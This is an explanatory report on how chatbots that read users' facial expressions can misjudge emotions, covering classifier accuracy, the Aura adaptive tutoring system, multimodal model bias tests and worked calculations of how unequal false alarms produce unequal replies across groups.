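Many errors are unrelated to group differences. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested eight products on 937 short videos. People posed one of six emotions on instruction in 467 of the videos, and students reacted to scenes from films and television in the other 470. Fourteen people also labeled all the videos.

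People who judged the videos chose the right label 72% of the time. The products' accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%. Guessing among six emotions would give about 17%. Emotient's Facet did best at 62%, followed by FaceReader at 57%, Microsoft's service at 53%, Affectiva's AFFDEX at 50% and MorphCast at 49%. Most of the people in the videos were White, so a lack of similar faces in the training data can't explain most of these errors.

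The two best products came close to human accuracy on the posed videos, but most products did worse on the spontaneous ones. The software's mistakes also resembled people's mistakes less on spontaneous faces than on posed ones. Dupré and colleagues suggest that the products had been trained mainly on posed expressions, which are stronger and more uniform. In an earlier test they cite, CERT, Facet's predecessor, recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones, while people's accuracy fell only from 88% to 79%. The expressions of people reading a chatbot's replies are presumably closer to the subtle ones.

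These products are several years old, and their successors may well be better. The test also included only three spontaneous videos of anger, so it provides very little evidence of how well the software recognises real anger.

A more basic limitation is that the collection's creators labelled each spontaneous video by their own judgement, so the test does not measure what the students felt.

### How often a feeling produces the expected face

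To find out how often people make the expected face, researchers have to measure the feeling and the face separately. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined the results of studies that did this for six emotions. When people felt one of the emotions, the full predicted expression appeared about 13% of the time on average, or 23% when partial expressions were counted. The correlation between the strength of a feeling and the strength of its expression averaged 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

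*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published reply, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It points out that the association is larger than 76% of the combined effects previously reported in personality and social psychology. It also argues that the association would have been larger still if the original analysis had included some relevant studies it left out, such as those that followed the same person through several emotions.

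Both conclusions are reasonable, because they answer different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings affect faces, but it is a weak basis for judging one person. If feeling and expression both follow a bell curve, and $r$ is the correlation between them, the chance that someone with a stronger than average expression also has a stronger than average feeling is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

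For a correlation of 0.30, this comes to about 60%, and a coin toss would give 50%.

The link can be much stronger when researchers compare a person with themselves. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis players, the correlation within each player was 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. By the same formula, the chance of a correct guess rises to about 70%. This supports calibrating software to each user. But people probably feel more, and hide less, after losing a point in a match than while typing to a bank's chatbot, so the correlation for chatbot users may be lower.

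People also make facial expressions for reasons other than the emotion they are supposed to show. Barrett and colleagues describe a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match. Only eight showed the broad smile, with raised cheeks, that many psychologists regard as a sign of real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. Viewers in Shanghai rated a baby-care commercial the most pleasant of five, yet EMO Scan scored their faces as slightly more negative during it than before it began. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* mentions an experiment in which a frustrating task made people smile. If a customer smiles in frustration at a chatbot's unhelpful answers, the chatbot could misclassify the smile as happiness and respond cheerfully.

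Professional actors don't reliably use a distinct expression for each emotion either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. The actors' faces were moderately consistent and distinctive only for fear, happiness and surprise. People also judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario.

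It is even harder to say how often someone who looks angry is angry. That depends on how often people scowl when they aren't angry, which Barrett and colleagues found most studies don't report. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating, as a chatbot user reading about mortgage rates may well be.

Suppose a classifier recognises every scowl without error in every group, and 50 of 1,000 customers are angry. Barrett and colleagues report that people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, averaged over several emotions. At that rate, 11 of the 50 angry customers would scowl. If 2% of the other 950 also scowl, an invented but modest figure, that adds 19 people. The classifier then labels 30 customers angry, 19 of them wrongly, and misses 39 of the 50 who are angry. If these rates were the same across races, ages and cultures, an audit would find no gap between groups,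 but the chatbot would still misread most of the angry customers in every group.

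## How a chatbot changes its reply to fit an inferred emotion

A user's face can affect a chatbot's reply in three ways. The developer can insert the emotion label into the language model's prompt, use a separate controller that picks a style of reply based on the label, or send the camera image directly to a multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text. With the first two methods, an auditor can compare the label with the face. A multimodal model may never produce a label, in which case the auditor can examine only its replies.

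### A label in the prompt

Writing the label into the prompt takes the least work, and Hume AI suggests this method to developers. Unless the developer adds a rule for using the label, the language model responds however it learned to in training. It might apologise, shorten its answer or carry on as normal, and the next version of the model might respond differently to the same label.

In *RE-LLM*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how much an emotion label affects a language model's responses, using speech instead of faces. They gave the model transcripts of emotional speech, once as plain text and once with the speaker's true emotion written in front. Another program scored each response from 0 to 2 on "emotional reaction" (how well it responds to the emotion) and "exploration" (how much it asks about the emotion).

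The label raised the emotional-reaction score only slightly on two of the three speech collections, from 1.78 to 1.82 and from 1.70 to 1.74. On the third, ESD, the score rose from 1.61 to 1.73. The effect on questions was much larger. The percentage gains that Chen and colleagues report imply that the exploration score rose from about 0.50 to 1.14 on ESD and from about 0.40 to 0.59 on podcast recordings. The main effect of a label may therefore be to make the chatbot ask users how they feel.

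The speakers in ESD read the same sentences in several tones of voice, so the information about emotion comes mostly from the label, not the words. The wording of the bank customer's question about closing times also gives little sign of her emotion. A wrong label would probably change the reply most on plain requests like hers, because nothing in the words contradicts it. But the experiment used only true labels, and a good model might ignore a label that didn't fit what the user had written.

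A system can apparently score well for warmth while misjudging the emotions of about a third of speakers. RE-LLM, built by Chen and colleagues, infers emotion from the speaker's voice. On the podcast recordings it named the right emotion about 64% of the time, yet it scored 6% higher for emotional reaction than the model given the true label in its prompt. A company that tuned its chatbot to such scores might not notice that the chatbot was soothing people whose emotions it had misread.

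### From webcam to a running belief

*Aura* describes a system of the same name in which a separate controller chooses among five reply styles while the language model is still generating text. The system's face classifier is a research model, not a commercial one.

Aura extracts features from the webcam picture and combines the ten most recent frames into seven emotion scores:

$$\mathbf{p}_t = \text{softmax}\big(W_h\,\text{LSTM}(\mathbf{f}_{t-9},\dots,\mathbf{f}_t) + \mathbf{b}_h\big)$$

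Here $\mathbf{f}_t$ is the features of the frame at time $t$, the LSTM is a network that processes frames in order, and $W_h$ and $\mathbf{b}_h$ are learned weights. The result is a score for each of neutral, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust and anger, and the scores add up to 1.

Someone reading an explanation of inflation is more likely to be confused or bored than disgusted, so Aura converts the seven scores into four states: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored. Its developers, at ETH Zürich, worked out the conversion from DAiSEE, a collection of over 9,000 short videos of people using online learning material. Each video comes with a rating from 0 to 3 for each of the four states. The weight that links emotion $k$ to state $j$ is

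$$w_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i L_{ij}\, p_{ik}}{\sum_i p_{ik}}$$

where $L_{ij}$ is the rating of video $i$ for state $j$, and $p_{ik}$ is the classifier's score for emotion $k$ in that video. The weight is an average rating in which videos count for more if the classifier found more of the emotion in them. Suppose there were only two videos. One has a frustration rating of 3 and an anger score of 0.6, and the other has a frustration rating of 0 and an anger score of 0.2. The weight from anger to frustration would be (3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.2) / 0.8, or 2.25. Aura multiplies a user's seven scores by these weights, adds a constant for each state and rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1.

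The conversion uses the same weights for every user. If the classifier detects anger in a resting face, the conversion counts some of that anger as frustration. This could affect older users in particular, because Aura's features come from a network trained on AffectNet, as were the research classifiers that often labelled calm older faces sad or angry. However, Aura's classifier has a different design, and nobody appears to have tested it on older faces.

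Aura smooths the score for each state over time:

$$\bar{s}_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\bar{s}_{t-1} + s_t}{2} & \text{if } s_t > 1.4\,\bar{s}_{t-1} \\[2mm] 0.8\,\bar{s}_{t-1} + 0.2\,s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A new frame's score normally counts for a fifth of the smoothed score, but it counts for half if it is more than 40% above the previous smoothed score. The developers describe this as protection against blinks, but it makes the smoothed score respond faster to sudden rises than to any other change. If the smoothed score for "frustrated" is 0.10 and one frame scores 0.50, the smoothed score jumps to 0.30, and it takes seven more frames at 0.10 to fall below 0.15. Seven frames last a fraction of a second, so a single bad frame does little harm. But if the raw score keeps alternating between 0.10 and 0.50, the smoothed score will stay above the raw average of 0.30. A resting face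 that is ambiguous to the classifier could produce this pattern.

Aura then updates its belief, which is a probability for each of the four states:

$$b_t(s') = \eta\; O(o_t \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

The sum predicts the user's state from the previous belief, $b_{t-1}$, using $T$, the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ given the style of the last reply, $a_{t-1}$. $O(o_t \mid s')$ is the chance of seeing the current smoothed scores, $o_t$, if the user is in state $s'$. The constant $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

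In a simplified example with two states and invented numbers, a user is concentrating, with her brow lowered. Aura starts with an 80% probability that she is engaged and a 20% probability that she is frustrated. Between observations, an engaged user has a 90% chance of staying engaged and a frustrated user has a 70% chance of staying frustrated, so the probabilities become 78% and 22% before Aura next analyzes her face. Her lowered brow produces scores that are three times as likely in a frustrated user as in an engaged one. The probability of frustration rises to 46% after this observation and to 64% after a second one like it.

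Because each belief starts from the last one, a stray reading has less effect, although the belief can also drift to the wrong state.

The developers had few long recordings of real users, so they had GPT-4o write 24,929 tutoring sessions and estimated both $T$ and $O$ from those. The controller could use $O$ to allow for the classifier's mistakes, which matters for fairness. If Aura's classifier often misread engaged older people as frustrated, a realistic $O$ for older users would make the controller give that reading little weight. But GPT-4o also wrote the readings in the synthetic sessions, so $O$ reflects errors it invented, and $O$ is the same for every user.

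### Choosing a style and switching mid-reply

The controller picks the style with the highest expected value:

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} b_t(s)\, Q^*(s,a)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the long-run value of using style $a$ when the user is in state $s$. The developers calculated these values in advance from the synthetic sessions, with a reward for engaged users, a penalty for frustrated, confused or bored ones, and a small penalty for each intervention.

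Suppose that carrying on as normal is worth 10 if the user is engaged and 2 if she is frustrated, while a more supportive style is worth 8 and 6 (these values are also invented). If Aura puts the probability of frustration at 46%, carrying on is worth about 6.3 on average and the supportive style about 7.1. Aura therefore switches to the supportive style, even though it rates the user as more likely to be engaged. With these values, it switches whenever the probability of frustration exceeds one third. A controller like this can change its reply to a user it has not labelled frustrated, and an audit that counted only the most likely state would miss the change.

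The method also calculates the value of each style as though the user's state will become clear at the next step, so an action gets no extra value for revealing that state. Aura also has no option to ask the user whether the explanation is working.

Aura switches styles only when the evidence for another style persists. After a switch, it can't switch again for three seconds, and a new style takes effect only at the end of a sentence. Like other kinds of smoothing, these rules filter out only brief errors.

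For each style, the developers trained a small add-on to the language model Llama-3-8B, known as a low-rank adapter. In each layer, the adapter adds a correction to the model's normal output:

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer, $W_0$ holds the original weights, which stay fixed, and $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's weights. With $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 32$, the model adds twice the product $BAx$. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, but its adapter holds only about 131,000, so Aura can swap adapters in under 10 milliseconds and continue the same conversation.

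The developers had a language model rewrite 500 neutral answers in each of the five styles to make the training examples. They had an automatic judge score the adapters from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including reasoning and following instructions.

| Style | Change to the reply | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| no adapter | none | 3.88 |
| analogy | explains the idea through a comparison | 3.88 |
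| example | adds a concrete case | 3.95 |
| acknowledgement | becomes more encouraging and supportive | 3.93 |
| summary | condenses the answer to its main points | 3.94 |
| simpler wording | uses basic vocabulary and short sentences | 3.54 |

Four of the styles did not lower the model's scores on this measure, so using one of them with the wrong person may be fairly harmless. The simpler wording scored below the unmodified model on all nine abilities. An illustration in the paper shows Aura switching to simpler wording for a user who seems confused and frustrated. If the classifier mislabels calm faces as frustrated more often in some group, that group may get more of the weakest replies.

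An unneeded change can also deprive the user of information. In one synthetic session about climate change, a user complains of too much information, the system's belief that the user is frustrated is 67%, and the chatbot offers to discuss only melting Arctic ice for now. This suits an overwhelmed user, but someone who had only frowned while reading would have to ask again for the rest. The simulated user also states the problem, which a real user whose face was misread would have no reason to do.

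The instructions for the acknowledgement style require the model to validate the user's difficulties indirectly and never mention feelings. This avoids telling a calm person that she is frustrated, but she also loses the clearest sign that the software has misread her. The bank's chatbot apologises for the frustration, so a customer it has misread can notice the error and object.

### What Aura's user study found

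The developers tested Aura on 20 people, mostly students, with an average age of 26. Participants had to learn to distinguish concepts that people often confuse, such as two kinds of statistical error. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7, talked to a chatbot until they felt ready, classified four new examples and rated their understanding again. Everyone used Aura, GPT-4o and plain Llama-3-8B, in varying order.

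The study measured learning gain as

$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{7 - \text{pre}}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that a participant reported. Someone who went from 3 to 6 would have a gain of 3/4, or 0.75.

| | Aura | GPT-4o | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent with the chatbot | 73 s | 93 s | 100 s |
| Self-rated learning gain | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| New examples classified correctly | 89.3% | 90.4% | 89.8% |
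| Participants who ranked it first | 11 | 4 | 5 |

The time saving is the best-supported result, as times differed significantly across the three systems (p = 0.002). Aura's learning gain was significantly higher than Llama-3's (p = 0.028) but not GPT-4o's, and the difference across all three systems was not significant (p = 0.167). Participants did equally well on the new examples whichever chatbot they had used. Aura therefore seems to have brought people to the same level of skill faster, and may have made them feel they understood more.

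It is much less clear that reading participants' faces contributed to this result. The developers argue that removing any component would reduce Aura to the plain Llama-3 they tested, but they could have kept the five styles and switched between them at random or on a timer. Participants praised Aura for being concise, and a chatbot that sometimes summarises would be more concise even without reading faces. Without a comparison to random or timed switching, the study provides stronger evidence for Aura's style of writing than for its use of the face.

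Participants also rated their own frustration, confusion, boredom and engagement after each task. The developers used these ratings to compare the chatbots, and average frustration and confusion were slightly but not significantly lower with Aura. They could also have used the ratings to check how often the emotion Aura inferred matched what people said they felt, but the paper reports no such check.

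The study also did not compare groups, and 20 people of similar age would have been too few to do so. The developers warn that facial expression models may fail to generalise across ethnicities, genders, ages and cultures, and that Aura may misinterpret people with facial paralysis. Aura's benefits are so far known only for young adults comfortable with technology.

### Multimodal models and the missing label

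A multimodal model can combine the user's face with their words and the rest of the scene. In principle, it could simply answer a calm question, as the attentive bank clerk does. But its developer can't inspect a table of weights like Aura's, and the emotion label the model gives when asked may not match whatever affects its ordinary replies.

These models can name most posed expressions. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* summarises a test on a standard set of 672 photographs, in which GPT-4o got 86% right, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. The models often mistook fear for surprise. All three are now several generations old.

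A model's measured performance also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated on 40 emotions. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and focused on the five emotions the experts agreed on most. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.468. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with a prompt that required it to name exactly 25 emotions per face, and 0.432 with a prompt that did not.

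The researchers also tested eleven smaller models with public weights. The models averaged 0.425 when they wrote out their ratings. When the researchers asked one yes-or-no question per emotion and measured the probability of "yes", they averaged 0.553, and all eleven agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did. Hume AI's commercial model scored 0.463 on these portraits. On the FACES photographs of real people, the yes-or-no method improved accuracy by an average of only three percentage points, and two models got worse.

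The main results are not broken down by age, sex or race, so they can't show a gap between groups. They show that an audit using a single prompt could find or miss a gap because of how the prompt is worded. Reading a model's probabilities may be the best way to learn what it can detect, but a chatbot's users get only text, so an audit of a chatbot also has to examine the text.

### Bias tests of general models

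*Faces of Fairness* (2025) compared expression labels by race, age and gender. The average disparity was largest for race in every model. Gender bias was largest in CLIP, which matches images with text descriptions, and ViT, an image network. But CLIP can't hold a conversation, and the other models were mostly research classifiers, so the results are only weak evidence about multimodal chatbots. The averages also combine four fairness measures whose values differ greatly in size. For two of the models, one measure, which compares the balance of missed and false detections, made up more than half of the average for race.

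*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) covers newer models, including GPT-5, but uses written captions instead of faces. The researchers swapped or removed the gender of the person in each caption and kept the reference labels the same. Because nothing else changes, this isolates gender better than photographs can. The method could help audit a chatbot that first turns the camera image into a written description, but it can't detect errors in reading the face.

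Most of the other recent tests use faces but don't measure expression recognition. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and three models with public weights on tasks such as estimating age and deciding whether two pictures show the same person. Gemini judged the pairs correctly 80.1% of the time for Asian women and 94.5% for the groups it did best on. On one set of videos, it estimated the age of people over 70 to within five years only 40% of the time, and the other three models did so 8% to 32% of the time. Age estimates this inaccurate would be a poor basis for choosing a face model adjusted for older users. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) likewise compares face matching, not expression recognition, across genders and ethnicities.

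In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked five small models to judge 100 personality traits from 5,010 photographs of faces, wording each question five ways. They left out words such as "happy" and "angry" because a face can show these emotions. Their bias score is the number of traits on which a model's answers differed significantly between groups, averaged over gender, race, age and skin tone. The five models scored between 98 and 100 out of 100.

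The bias may be smaller than those scores suggest. A trait counts if even one of the five wordings produces a significant difference, so an unbiased model could score as high as 23, because $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$. With thousands of photographs, even a tiny difference can be significant. The scores therefore show that differences are nearly everywhere, but they don't measure how large those differences are. The direction of the differences is more worrying. For example, all five models linked men with most of the negative traits and women with almost none.

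In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o chose which of two faces ranked higher on traits such as trustworthiness and competence. In 75% of cases, it picked the face that human ratings would predict. For competence, it did so in 88% of cases, compared with about 63% for people. GPT-4o therefore judges character from facial features that are not evidence of it. If it judged mood from the same features, the bank customer's heavy brow would count against her, but neither of these studies tested that.

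*FAIR_XAI* (2026) comes closer to what an emotion-adaptive chatbot does, because its models assess people's wellbeing from recordings. The accuracy of one model, Phi-3.5-Vision, differed by 14.9 percentage points between white and non-white people. The researchers also trained classifiers on different combinations of text, audio and facial information from another model, Qwen2-VL, and measured how much the error rates differed between men and women. Adding faces to text raised the difference from 0.153 to 0.418, the largest of the seven combinations, and lowered accuracy, which was highest with text alone. This result comes from one model on one dataset, but it gives developers a reason not to assume that adding a camera can only help.

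### Video chatbots on sale in late 2026

Google released a commercial chatbot with a face of its own in September 2026. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar* (Chang and Zheng, 2026) describes it as giving Google's conversational AI a "near real-time visual presence". *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars want to make support bots feel more human* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the avatar is meant for uses such as customer service, and that it adapts its own lip movements and facial expressions as it switches between 97 languages. MediaPost's *Google Launches Conversational Avatar* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the avatar "listens, sees and speaks". It could use the camera to read the customer's expression, or only to look at an object such as a broken appliance.

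Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) introduces a video persona that the company launched in November. It also focuses on the chatbot's own face, including its gaze and blinks, and on the timing of its replies. The company modelled Emma's expressions on a real actress, and it cites the finding that professional actors portray the same emotion in widely different ways. That variation is as good a reason not to expect a standard angry face from Emma's users as it is not to give her one.

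Hume AI and MorphCast, by contrast, openly sell emotion scores for use in chatbots. The makers' descriptions of Google's avatar and Emma don't make clear whether a user's expression changes the reply. An outside tester could find out by playing the chatbot the same recorded question many times, changing only the expression on the speaker's face. If the replies varied more than they do when the expression stays the same, the chatbot would be reacting to the expression. Repeating the test with neutral faces of different ages and skin tones would show whether age or skin tone also affects the reply.

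## How unequal labels become unequal replies: a worked calculation

A chatbot can treat two groups of users unequally even if its response policy ignores group membership. Suppose a bank's chatbot opens with an apology and reassurance whenever the software labels a customer "frustrated", and otherwise just answers. If the software gives that label to calm older customers more often than to calm young ones, older customers will get more apologies they don't need. How much worse off they are depends on how often customers are frustrated, how often the software makes each kind of mistake, and how much each wrong reply harms them.

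### Expected loss

Expected loss combines these quantities into the average cost of a reply. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use it to choose among classifiers, and it extends easily to a chatbot. For group $g$, it is

$$L_g = \sum_s \sum_o P(s)\,P_g(o \mid s)\,\ell(r(o), s)$$

- $s$ is the user's true state, here frustrated or calm, and $o$ is the label.
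- $P(s)$ is the share of turns on which users are in that state. A turn is one message and its reply.
- $P_g(o \mid s)$ is the chance that a member of group $g$ in state $s$ gets label $o$. For calm users and the label "frustrated", it is the false positive rate.
- $r(o)$ is the reply that the response policy gives for that label.
- $\ell(r(o), s)$ is the loss, meaning what that reply costs a user in that state.

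Only $P_g(o \mid s)$ depends on the group. The formula therefore assumes that both groups are frustrated equally often and that a given mistake costs everyone the same. Under those assumptions, any difference between groups A and B comes from the labels:

$$L_B - L_A = \sum_s P(s) \sum_o \big[P_B(o \mid s) - P_A(o \mid s)\big]\,\ell(r(o), s)$$

If the chatbot gives the same reply whatever the label, the loss in each state is the same for every label. The differences in brackets add up to zero, because each group's label probabilities add up to 1, so the chatbot inherits no gap. Hardt and colleagues make the same point about classifiers that always give the same answer. They also show that if a score is independent of group given the true state, so is any decision based on that score alone.

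For policies that do use the label, the size of the gap has an upper limit. It depends on the total variation distance, which *Fair Representation* (2021) defines as half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For users in state $s$, this is

$$d_s = \frac{1}{2}\sum_o \big|P_A(o \mid s) - P_B(o \mid s)\big|$$

The distance is 0 if the two groups get each label equally often and 1 if they never get the same label. To turn group A's mix of labels into group B's, one would have to change the label on a share $d_s$ of the turns. At worst, every one of those turns would go from a reply that costs nothing to one that costs the maximum loss, $M$. So

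$$|L_B - L_A| \le M \sum_s P(s)\,d_s$$

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves a limit of this kind for yes-or-no decisions. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) proves that such a decision can't separate two groups more than its input data already does.

These guarantees cover only policies that rely on the label alone. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows that a series of decisions can be unfair even if each one is fair. Suppose the bank adds software that checks the user's words, and the chatbot apologises only if both the face and the words seem frustrated. Each check wrongly flags 10% of calm turns in both groups. In group A the errors are independent, so both checks are wrong on 1% of calm turns. In group B they always coincide, perhaps because the people with stern faces also write bluntly, so both are wrong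 on 10%. Separate audits of the two checks would find no gap, but group B would get ten times as many needless apologies per calm turn.

### Two groups and one rule

The numbers in this example are invented. Each group has 1,000 turns, and users are frustrated on 5% of them. The software recognises 70% of the frustrated turns in both groups. It wrongly labels 5% of group A's calm turns frustrated, and 15% of group B's.

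| Per 1,000 turns | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated, labelled frustrated | 35 | 35 |
| Frustrated, not labelled frustrated | 15 | 15 |
| Calm, labelled frustrated | 47.5 | 142.5 |
| Calm, not labelled frustrated | 902.5 | 807.5 |
| Positive predictive value | 42% | 20% |

Group B gets 95 more needless apologies per 1,000 turns. If each does its recipient one unit of harm, the gap is 95 units, or 0.095 per turn. The harm assigned to missed frustration doesn't affect the gap, because the software misses 15 frustrated turns in each group.

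The distance between the groups' labels is 0.10 on calm turns and 0 on frustrated ones, which averages 0.095 across all turns. If a needless apology is the mistake with the largest loss, the upper limit equals the actual gap of 0.095. If missed frustration has a loss of four units, the limit rises to 0.38 but the gap stays at 0.095, so the limit can greatly overstate the gap.

The software's overall accuracy is 94% for group A and 84% for group B. Both are above the 70–80% that McCrea, Geršak and Novak tentatively considered acceptable in *Absolute and Relative User Perception of Classification Accuracy*, but that standard doesn't suit a chatbot whose users are mostly calm, since one that never apologised would be 95% accurate here. The standard comes from a study in which 80 people played a video game that they were told would adjust its difficulty to their brain activity. Players had more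 fun when the classification was more accurate (a correlation of 0.46).

### Ten turns with the same face

The software can make an error at each turn of a conversation. If these errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten calm turns would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, for group A and $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or 80%, for group B.

Errors on one face are not independent, however, because many of their causes last for the whole conversation. Noldus' manual page *FaceReader 10* describes calibration for someone who "looks angry or sad by nature", and that person will look much the same on the tenth turn as on the first. Men's neutral faces also have a lasting resemblance to anger, which *The Expressive Triad* found in both their texture and their shape. The camera's position can also cause lasting errors. Most laptops have the camera above the screen, and Noldus (2026) warns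 that this position may bias FaceReader slightly towards "angry", because people tend to tilt their heads when they show anger.

Suppose one in ten members of group B are mislabeled on 60% of their calm turns, and the rest on 10%. The average is still 15%. Over ten calm turns, about 69% of the group get at least one false alarm, down from 80%, but the members with the higher error rate get six each on average, while the rest average one. In the most extreme case, 15% of the group would get a needless apology on every calm turn and the other 85% would never get one.

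The formula gives the same result in these cases because it adds up the harm from each turn separately. But a sixth apology is probably more irritating than the first. In *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025), some software engineers described annoyance at an ill-suited answer structure that turned into frustration as they used the model more. If the same is true of misplaced apologies, the average understates the harm when errors repeatedly affect the same people.

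### What each wrong reply costs

The time a false alarm wastes depends on what the chatbot does with the label. If it adds a needless apology that takes ten seconds to read, Group B's 95 extra false alarms waste about 16 minutes per 1,000 turns. If it simplifies its answer instead, a calm user may have to ask again for the missing detail. At 30 seconds each time, the same false alarms waste about 48 minutes. If it transfers the user to a member of staff and the wait is five minutes, they waste nearly eight hours. The times per false alarm are also invented.

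A user who doesn't notice that the chatbot has simplified its answer won't ask for what was left out, and may make a decision without it. Needless transfers also take up staff time, so customers who do need a person wait longer.

*Aura* argues that false alarms might lead only to temporary use of a less suitable style. This is less reassuring for a user whose resting face the classifier keeps misreading. The controller's small penalty for each intervention also doesn't measure how much a wrong one harms the user.

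Missing a user's frustration often does only modest harm too. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,536 ChatGPT messages from 36 undergraduates in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, and describe how students recover from poor answers by rephrasing, adding context or starting again. A frustrated bank customer can do the same, though it takes some extra work.

When a chatbot misses acute distress, the user may be in danger and unable to correct the chatbot. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model that follows safety guidelines more consistently. A false alarm under this policy does the user little harm, since another model answers the question. Transferring the user to a person or alerting a relative when nothing was wrong would be a much more serious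 mistake.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

We assign a loss of 1 to each needless apology and a loss of $m$ to each missed frustrated turn. A chatbot that never adapts misses all 50 frustrated turns, so its loss is $50m$ for either group. The adaptive chatbot's loss is $47.5 + 15m$ for group A and $142.5 + 15m$ for group B.

| Cost of a miss, $m$ | No adaptation, either group | Adaptation, group A | Adaptation, group B |
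|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 62.5 | 157.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 77.5 | 172.5 |
| 5 | 250 | 122.5 | 217.5 |

Adaptation makes both groups worse off if a miss is no worse than a needless apology, and helps both if a miss is five times as bad. In between, it can help one group and harm the other. At $m = 2$, for example, it reduces group A's loss by 22.5 units and increases group B's by 72.5. A company that tested the chatbot mainly on members of group A would see an improvement and might release it to everyone.

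The break-even point is the number of false alarms divided by the number of correct alarms. Adaptation helps group A if a miss does more harm than 47.5 / 35, or about 1.4, needless apologies. For group B, a miss has to do more harm than 142.5 / 35, or about 4.1, needless apologies.

A true positive rate of 70% is probably too high. If it were 22%, the rate at which people made the expected face in Barrett and colleagues' review, the break-even points would rise to 4.3 for group A and 13 for group B.

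### How often users are frustrated

The break-even points also depend on the base rate, the share of turns on which users are frustrated. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) provides a higher figure to try. Of the 824 user messages to ChatGPT it analyses, 17.8% came just after a reply that the user had reported being dissatisfied with. The messages come from a dataset about dissatisfaction, so dissatisfaction may well be less common in ordinary use, and a dissatisfied user is not necessarily frustrated. The table keeps the error rates from the invented example and changes only the base rate.

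| Turns with a frustrated user | Extra false alarms for B, per 1,000 turns | Positive predictive value, A and B | Break-even cost of a miss, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 12% and 5% | 7.1 and 21.2 |
| 5% | 95 | 42% and 20% | 1.4 and 4.1 |
| 17.8% | 82 | 75% and 50% | 0.3 and 1.0 |

Group B's extra false alarms hardly change, because most turns are calm in every row. But the case for adapting at all changes a lot. At 1%, soothing is worthwhile for group B only if a miss is at least 21 times as bad as a needless apology, whereas at 17.8% it is worthwhile even if the two are about equally bad.

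The base rate matters inside the chatbot too. *Aura* set up its controller using synthetic sessions in which users were frustrated 18.28% of the time. If a reading is three times as likely from a frustrated user as from a calm one, it should raise the probability of frustration from 18.28% to about 40%, but from 5% to only about 14%. A controller set up with too high a base rate will therefore act on weaker evidence than it should.

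Acute distress is far rarer than frustration. heise's *ChatGPT*, an article about OpenAI's safety changes, gives the company's estimate that about 0.01% of messages indicate a problem such as psychosis or mania. In a million messages from each group, that would be 100. With the error rates from the invented example, the software would recognise 70 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms for group A and 150,000 for group B. Missing such a message could be bad enough to justify hundreds of false alarms. But a face label this inaccurate is useless for deciding when to call in a person, because few companies could have staff check 5% of all calm messages, let alone 15%.

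The calculation so far is for two groups that are frustrated equally often. In practice, one group may be frustrated more often, for example because the chatbot understands its English less well. Even a policy that ignores the label would then miss more frustration in that group and have a higher loss for it, but the labels would not be the cause of that gap.

Unequal base rates also make it harder to say what equal treatment would be. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, derives this relation between the false positive rate (FPR), the true positive rate (TPR), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the base rate $p$:

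$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

The software's false positive rate for group A is 5%. Suppose a third group is frustrated on 10% of turns, and the software has the same true positive rate and positive predictive value as for group A. The false positive rate for this group must then be 10.6%. Calm members of this group would get needless apologies about twice as often as calm members of group A, even though a "frustrated" label is equally likely to be correct in both groups. To lower the rate to 5% without making the label less likely to be correct, the software would have to catch only 33% of this group's frustrated turns.

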